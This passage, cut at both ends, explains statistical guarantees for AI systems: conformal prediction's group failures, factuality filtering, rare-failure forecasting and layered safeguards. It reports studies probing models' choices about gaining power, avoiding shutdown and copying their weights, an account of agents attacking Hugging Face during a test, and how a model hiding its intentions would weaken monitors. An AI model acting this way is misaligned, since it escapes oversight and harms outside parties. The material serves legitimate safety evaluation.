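This is a good defence of the last three rows of the table, since all three systems use Gaussian noise or a whole-number version of it, but it does not apply to every method. A company might publish a list of popular search phrases by adding noise to each phrase's count and listing the phrases whose noisy counts pass a threshold. If only one person typed a phrase, an unusually large noise value could push its count over the threshold, and the list would show it word for word. Here δ does measure the chance of a full disclosure, so readers need to know the method as well as the value of δ.

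Deployers accept a positive δ because it often allows more accurate results at the same ε, as *Differential Privacy* (2014) notes.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, such as "flu or pneumonia", instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which this set contains the right answer. The deployer chooses a permitted error rate α, often 10%, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

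Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a calibration procedure that works with any trained model:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
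3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
4. For each new case, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With 500 calibration cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If C(X) is the set returned for a new case X, and Y is the right answer, then

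$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P[\,Y\in C(X)\,]\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof ranks the scores and makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. It therefore falls within the first 451 places with probability 451/501, or just over 90%.

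### Average coverage and coverage for each group

The guarantee holds on average over all cases. Suppose a hospital uses the method on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom belong to a minority. The sets contain the right diagnosis for none of those 50 and for 900 of the other 950. Coverage is exactly the promised 90%, but the guarantee is practically vacuous for the minority patients.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example with a group of 10%. The size of the group limits how far its coverage can fall. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, state that a group making up a share π of all cases can fall short of the target by at most α(1 − π)/π. This gives the following limits if average coverage is exactly on target:

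| Group's share of cases | Lowest possible coverage, 90% target | Lowest possible coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |

A system can miss every member of a group whose share is no larger than the permitted error rate.

Milder versions of this problem, and sometimes severe ones, occur in real data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that average coverage met the target in a standard collection of skin images, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

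Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, tested a program that predicts whether a drug will fail in clinical trials because it is toxic. Toxic compounds made up 8% of the data. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets included the label "toxic" for only 4.2% of the toxic compounds. This figure is imprecise because each test set had only about 28 toxic compounds, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than 85 points. Checking only overall coverage would not have revealed the problem.

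### When the set says nothing

The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group or class. In the toxicity test, this raised coverage of toxic compounds to 94.6%, but it also raised the average number of labels per set from 0.99 to 1.75, out of a possible two. For at least three quarters of the compounds, the set therefore contained both "toxic" and "not toxic", which made it certain to be correct but useless to a chemist.

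Any model can meet any coverage target in this way. A program that guesses at random among ten equally common diagnoses reaches 90% coverage if it lists nine of them on average. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the scores. Deployers should therefore report set size along with coverage.

Small groups make the problem worse because they provide few calibration cases. With a 95% target and 18 cases, step 3 requires the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which does not exist. The textbook solution is to include every possible answer. To avoid having to do so, a group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

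Zhong and colleagues faced this problem when predicting how Alzheimer's disease would progress. An unlimited range is useless to a doctor, so they used the largest available score as the threshold. With n cases, this gives coverage of only n/(n + 1), or 50% for a single case. At a 95% target, with a separate threshold for each group, coverage was 58% for patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease and 72.5% for patients with the most severe dementia. With one threshold for everybody, coverage for the patients with the most severe dementia was 87.5%.

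In the study, standard methods gave the high-risk group too little coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and error rate. The detailed results show that separate thresholds caused many of these failures, although the abstract attributes all of them to a single threshold. Combining calibration data from several rounds of training, with the general threshold as a minimum, restored 95% coverage for patients with severe dementia but made their prediction ranges about 60% wider than those from a single pooled threshold.

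### Removing doubtful claims from a language model's answer

A language model can give too many plausible answers to list them all. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make an answer less specific until it is probably true. Their method splits the answer into claims, scores how reliable each one seems, removes those below a threshold and joins the rest into a new text. To calibrate the threshold, they checked the claims in a set of sample answers by hand. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims, and then used the ranking procedure above to choose one threshold for future answers.

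The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new answer contains no false claims. This permits false claims in a share α of answers, and an empty answer counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. For short biographies, setting α = 20% raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of all claims. On search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth. Most biographies lost around half of their claims but still contained some information, so the method did not work simply by refusing the hard questions.

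Stricter targets are much more expensive. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that look up documents in several steps before answering. They used two models from 2024 and three sets of 60 questions, and counted an answer as fully supported if a language model judged every remaining claim to be supported. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers passed. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% did, but most of the text was gone:

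| Model and question set | Claims kept, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 32% | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 41% | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 28% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 20% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
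| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 60% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions are the clearest case of a guarantee met by returning empty answers. When the target rose from 80% to 95%, the share of empty answers rose from 35% to 90%. The share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%, so the stricter target barely helped users who received an answer.

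The filter deletes so much partly because the calibration sets are small. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so a 95% target put the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores. One answer with a confident false claim could then make the filter delete almost everything. The figures for non-empty answers are also rough, since in the worst case only about three of the 30 test answers had any text left. Larger calibration sets and better scores might preserve more text.

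### When the data change after calibration

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* by calibrating the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large for mathematics.

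They also replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target, but the filter then deleted many more answers completely. A deployer would also have to know how many false claims to expect, because adding too few left the results well below the target.

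Even the way an organisation runs a model can invalidate the calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices. They tested eight small models on a multiple-choice exam with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they did not match, it averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case.

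For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 70% to a wrong one, and the calibrated threshold admits answers with at least 20%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so the right answer's probability falls to about 16% and it is excluded from the set. The threshold no longer fits the model's probabilities, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

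The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches increased coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting the deployer might use and keeping the most generous threshold. This restores the guarantee for all those settings, but makes the sets larger.

Researchers have developed similar remedies for changes in the mix of cases. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) estimates which group a new case belongs to and adjusts the threshold, though coverage is then somewhat higher than necessary. For factual claims, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an earlier method that extends the guarantee to separate groups of prompts, because a guarantee that holds on average may not hold for every topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also guarantees the target for each group, but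 small groups get stricter thresholds and keep fewer of their claims.

### "95% confident that at least 95% of cases are safe"

The coverage formula averages over all the calibration samples that a deployer could have drawn, but the deployer uses only one, which may give below-average coverage. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage of a single system typically lies between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Smaller samples are much less dependable. With a 95% target and 30 calibration cases, as in Rehman and Yeh's tests, average coverage is 96.8%, but about one system in five will have less than 95%.

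Some guarantees use two numbers to separate failures of the system from failures of the testing procedure. An example is "95% confident that at least 95% of cases are safe". Here "at least 95% of cases" describes how often the finished system works, while "95% confident" describes how often the testing procedure leads to a true statement, much like the error allowance in randomized smoothing.

The simplest way to justify such a statement is to test randomly chosen cases and find no failures. Fifty-nine successes in a row are enough, because if fewer than 95% of cases were safe, the probability of that result would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. In conformal prediction, the deployer can obtain the same kind of statement by choosing a more cautious threshold, such as the 962nd smallest of 1,000 calibration scores instead of the 951st.

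With 135 successful tests, a deployer can raise the confidence to 99.9%, but the statement still allows 5% of cases to be unsafe, or 500 people in a hospital with 10,000 patients. The original statement also places no limit on the failure rate when the test sample was misleading, which can happen 5% of the time. With both allowances, it guarantees only a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, that a randomly chosen case is safe.

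The unsafe 5% may also all belong to one group of patients. To make the statement about each of ten groups, a hospital needs 59 successful tests in every group, or 590 in total. To be 95% confident that all ten statements are true at once, it needs about twice as many.

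## Small failure rates multiplied by deployment scale

A permitted failure rate of 5% allows up to 500 failures in a hospital with 10,000 patients. Developers of large AI services aim for much lower rates, but they also handle far more cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models process billions of queries a day. A per-query failure probability therefore means little without the number of queries.

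### From one request to a billion

Suppose a service handles N requests and each fails with probability p. The average number of failures is Np. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

With p at one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Requests | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
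| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. If each of N requests fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. This is close to the probability of at least one failure only when Np is small. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives both as 1 for a million queries with a one-in-a-million risk, but the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

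Multiplying the failure rate by the number of answers gives the correct average number of failures even if failures are linked, but the chance of at least one failure depends on how they are linked. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and works perfectly except on one day in a million, when a faulty update spoils all of them. It averages 1,000 failures a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is only one in a million.

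An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a single bad step can cause harm. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Reducing that chance below 1% requires a risk of about one in 100,000 per step. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry 0.2% per step, the average is still 0.1%, but only 43% of tasks contain a failure, because the failures cluster in the risky tasks.

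OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that models that work for longer have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI's staff began using such a model, it failed in ways the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

### What a clean test result proves

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

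$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The 59 successful tests that showed at least 95% of cases to be safe are an example of the rule, since 3/59 is about 5%. The last column below applies the limit to a service with a billion requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on p | Average daily failures it permits |
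|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

Test sets for language models usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. A model that passes all 1,000 queries in a test may never fail in use, but the upper bound this result sets on its failure rate is practically vacuous for a service of this size.

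The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the testers notice every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aircraft designers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

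*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would run for about 114 years before one of them failed. If the software receives ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

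Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability.

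Self-driving cars have a less demanding safety target, but it is also hard to verify by testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they match human drivers in the United States, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

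Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run many copies at once. A company that answers a billion requests a day has enough computers to run three billion tests in three days. Judging the answers is harder than generating them. One person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 950 years without a break, so developers have to rely on automatic judges, which also make errors. Testing also has to start over with every new model, unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

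### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. One can estimate this by repeating the query many times. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.5% will probably look harmless if testers try it once, but it may produce the behaviour within a few hundred tries.

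Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries there are, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. The method predicts how fast this maximum rises, in three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, aψ + b, to the logarithm of that share.
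3. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n should exceed:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Here a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In this theory, the highest values from many sources follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel pattern.

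Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the magnitude of the exponent by a third. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would not show either figure.

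From this line, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. The last of these is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which extends the earlier formula to queries with different risks.

They tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give harmful information in response, mostly by computing the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes much less compute than generating thousands of answers.

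To study misaligned actions, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to make a model act as, for example, a sales or health assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere, and recorded how likely it was to choose the misaligned answer under each system prompt.

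The table compares the errors of this method with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Error, top-ten method | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
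| At least one harmful output, misuse, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse, it was that close 86% of the time when 900 test queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

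If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was still 1.7, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell in advance whether it will be one of these.

Forecasts based on a specific sentence also miss other ways of giving the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had always picked the same one (54%), but this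 rose to 79% when the choice made a large difference.

The method relies on ten data points, so a slightly different test set can change the forecast considerably, and the forecasts come without uncertainty ranges. The largest deployments in the study had 500,000 queries, and none was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check, because testing a billion queries is too expensive. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results do not cover attackers who learn from failed attempts or users who find new uses for a model.

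The method therefore gives a useful warning but does not replace the 3/n limit, because its forecast is accurate only if the straight line continues. The 3/n limit is weak, but it holds for any system if the test queries are a fair sample.

### Measuring very small probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, try to directly estimate the probability that a model produces an exactly defined unwanted output on a given distribution of inputs. Plain sampling does not work if that probability is far below one over the number of samples. A tester who tries a million inputs will almost certainly see no failures whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

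Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Importance sampling tests inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then corrects the estimate for having chosen them. The alternative extrapolates to the rare case from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton tested only whether a particular token was a small model's most likely next token, which is far simpler than deciding whether a long answer is harmful.

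*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones, each a step closer to the failure, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million, and a tester can measure each step with a few hundred samples. According to the paper, removing the correlations between a model's internal signals does not make the signals independent, and treating them as independent mainly leads to overestimates of rare-event probabilities.

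Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful answers in ordinary language. They started with five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and asked 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. In one run, each model always picked its most probable next token. In the other, it answered every question 10,000 times with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

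| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did at first, but more after 1,000 attempts.

An automatic judge flagged harmful answers, and with 10,000 answers per question, even a rare mistake can add a question to the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer false alarms than that. Even if every answer flagged for Olmo was harmless, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 50,000. The large differences between models are therefore probably real, though the exact percentages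 may be somewhat high.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers to every question, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes it more likely to comply. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version answers a question harmfully half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 times, each harmful answer counts, on average, as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. A sample of 500 contains about 250 harmful answers, which add up to 0.05 after weighting and give the correct estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

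The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It works less well if the original model fails in a way that its unsafe version rarely does. Most samples will then miss that failure, so the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question, without trying to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the next user's question. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk across questions they had not tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that the top-ten method predicts its rare failures better. This makes decisions about the model easier but does not necessarily make it fail less often.

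### The rates that developers publish

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users it then claimed, these rates come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The rates measure how often users appear to be in a mental health crisis and don't show that the model failed any of them.

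OpenAI also reported that in an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied directly to the 1.2 million people. But even if the failure rate in ordinary use were a hundred times lower, giving each of those people one answer a week would still produce about 1,100 failures a week.

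Whether 1,100 failures are acceptable depends on what failure rate the developer considers tolerable, and developers have mostly avoided stating one. A safety case would be the natural place to state it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it declined to set a target, partly because it did not yet have the information it needed.

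OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system with dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, and not the model's later use. The commentator thezvi's list of the guidelines' main points, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, includes an account of the risks that remain after all precautions, but no tolerable failure rate.

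### More use and human error

Defenders of a small failure rate can object that a service with ten times as many users will have ten times as many failures but will also do ten times as much good, and that each user's risk stays the same. Someone who sends ten requests a day to a service that fails once in a million requests has only a 0.4% chance of a failure in a year.

This is a good answer when failures are minor or when the people at risk also benefit, but it is weaker when the failures harm others. If a model occasionally helps someone attack a company's computers, the company gains nothing from the useful answers that millions of users received, and its risk depends on the total number of such failures.

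Another objection is that people make mistakes too. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 33,000 people die. Cars that halved this rate would still kill more than 16,000 people a year, but banning them would lead to as many additional deaths. A deployer who can show that a system does better than the people it replaces therefore has a strong case for using it, however many failures remain.

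Comparing a model's failure rate with that of humans requires data on both, however. Driving has reliable statistics on deaths, but nobody has comparable figures for how often friends give bad advice to someone in a crisis. People also have different weaknesses, while every copy of a model has the same ones, so a flaw in handling one kind of request appears everywhere at once. A model that is better on average than human experts could still cause more failures of the same kind in a single day than they would.

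### Do layers of safeguards multiply?

Developers rarely depend on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring, restricted computing environments and the model's training, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI adds that in July 2026 its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that this showed why OpenAI should not rely on restricted environments alone.

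It is tempting to multiply the failure rates. If monitoring misses 1% of harmful actions and a restricted environment fails to stop 1%, the two together would let through one in 10,000. The correct formula is

$$P[\text{both fail}]=P[A\text{ fails}]\times P[B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails}].$$

The last term is safeguard B's failure rate on the harmful actions that A fails to stop. It equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the two safeguards fail independently. If every action that gets past A also gets past B, the term is 1, and the combination still lets through 1% of harmful actions.

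In Butler and Finelli's flight software example, three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million, and the computer follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's failure probability is then about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions don't fail independently, that probability could be as high as 1%.

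Experiments have contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Short tests cannot rule out such joint failures in more reliable systems. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

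There are reasons to expect similar overlaps in AI safeguards. Developers often use one language model to monitor another, and models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots. OpenAI notes that monitoring works better when a model states its intention to cheat. If training failed and a model learned to conceal its intentions, monitoring would also be weaker, so the two safeguards would tend to fail together.

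Testers can measure the last term of the formula by collecting actions that the monitor missed and trying them against the restricted environment. If the environment stops 300 of them in a row, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for such actions. But if the monitor misses only 1% of harmful actions, finding 300 takes about 30,000 attempts. Testers would need the same number to establish a combined failure rate of at most one in 10,000 by testing both safeguards together, so testing them separately saves few attempts unless there is a quicker way to find actions that the monitor misses.

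Even when safeguards' failures are correlated, adding a second safeguard can only reduce the number of harmful actions that get through, unless people become careless because they rely on it. OpenAI's claim that layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard" is therefore true even if the failures aren't independent. But a claim that two safeguards that each stop 99% of harmful actions will together stop 99.99% requires evidence about how often both miss the same action.

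### When the average is the wrong number

A per-query failure probability is an average over a distribution of requests, and an attacker does not draw requests from that distribution. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to a particular phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary requests. The average failure rate is one in a million, but for an attacker who knows the phrase it is 100%. If the phrase spreads online, the average rises even though the model has not changed.

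An attacker who knows no such phrase can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. Angell and colleagues show how large this effect can be even for someone who repeats the same question. Limiting the number of attempts and blocking accounts that make many suspicious requests can help, but only if the attacker cannot open new accounts. A certificate for a prompt covers every change within its radius, not just the average change, but an attacker can make a larger one.

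Averages also mislead when a single failure would be a catastrophe, because what matters then is the chance that even one occurs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To keep the chance of any such failure below 1% over ten years at a billion requests a day, the probability per request would have to be below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculated almost the same figure for each input to flight software. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is this low would take about 3,000 years of the service's entire traffic without a failure.

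Most requests could not lead to such a catastrophe, so a developer could reach this target by making failures very rare on the few that could. But attackers would try hardest to cause failures on those requests, and the calculation assumes that there are no attackers.

thezvi draws a related line in discussing accidents during AI training. He quotes a critic, Sean Heelan, who expects AI companies to guarantee that their training will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it stayed well within what the company could pay and the company did pay. He regards potentially unlimited damage as a very different situation. A company can compensate victims for 1,000 small failures a day out of its revenue, but it cannot do so for a failure that destroys more than it owns.

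## How the numbers are chosen and disclosed

Companies that run large AI services have mostly avoided stating what failure rate they would tolerate. Organisations that use differential privacy, however, must choose a value of ε before they can calculate how much noise to add. Many publish that value, so outsiders can compare their choices.

### What organisations choose

For *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, Khavkin and Toch searched academic databases, company research blogs and personal blogs, and kept 140 of the 307 documents they found. Only 42 of the 140 describe deployments, 32 by companies and 10 by government bodies or non-profits. Another 81 are academic studies and 17 give background, though the abstract presents all 140 as implementations. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 in academic studies.

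These medians are hard to compare. Khavkin and Toch converted guarantees for continuous data collection to a daily ε where they could, but left one-off releases unchanged. Most of the companies' guarantees cover a period such as a day or a month. If a company uses ε = 2.7 every day, simple addition gives a total of 81 after 30 days, so its users may have a weaker guarantee than people in a single government release with ε = 5.8.

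Some of the conversions are also doubtful. Khavkin and Toch list RAPPOR, Google's old system for Chrome, at ε = 25.63 per day, although Google's analysis put the loss at no more than 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime. They list Microsoft's Windows telemetry at 1.672 per day, but Desfontaines gives the same figure for every six hours, which would come to about 6.7 per day.

The gap between academic and commercial values is too large for such errors to explain. Academic studies of simple counts commonly used an ε between 0.05 and 0.2, while Google and Apple used values up to 8 for similar counts. Khavkin and Toch suggest that researchers mostly work with small, fixed datasets, while companies collect data continuously. Many companies also add noise on each user's device, which requires a larger ε for the same accuracy.

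In two cases, the same organisation both published research on a method and deployed it. Microsoft's researchers tested a method for finding common phrases in users' messages with ε between 0.5 and 4, and used 3 as their representative setting. Microsoft then deployed it at ε = 4 to help train its reply suggestions. Going from 3 to 4 raises the limit on how much an attacker's odds can grow from a factor of 20 to a factor of 55, though Khavkin and Toch describe it as a 33% weaker guarantee. Google, by contrast, deployed a smaller ε than it tested. It tested the software that selects searches to display on Google Trends at ε = 6 and deployed it at ε = 2, with an extra rule that excludes searches made by fewer than 50 people. However, this ε covers only one user's contribution to one search query, so the total is larger for someone who makes many sensitive searches.

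### The reasons they give

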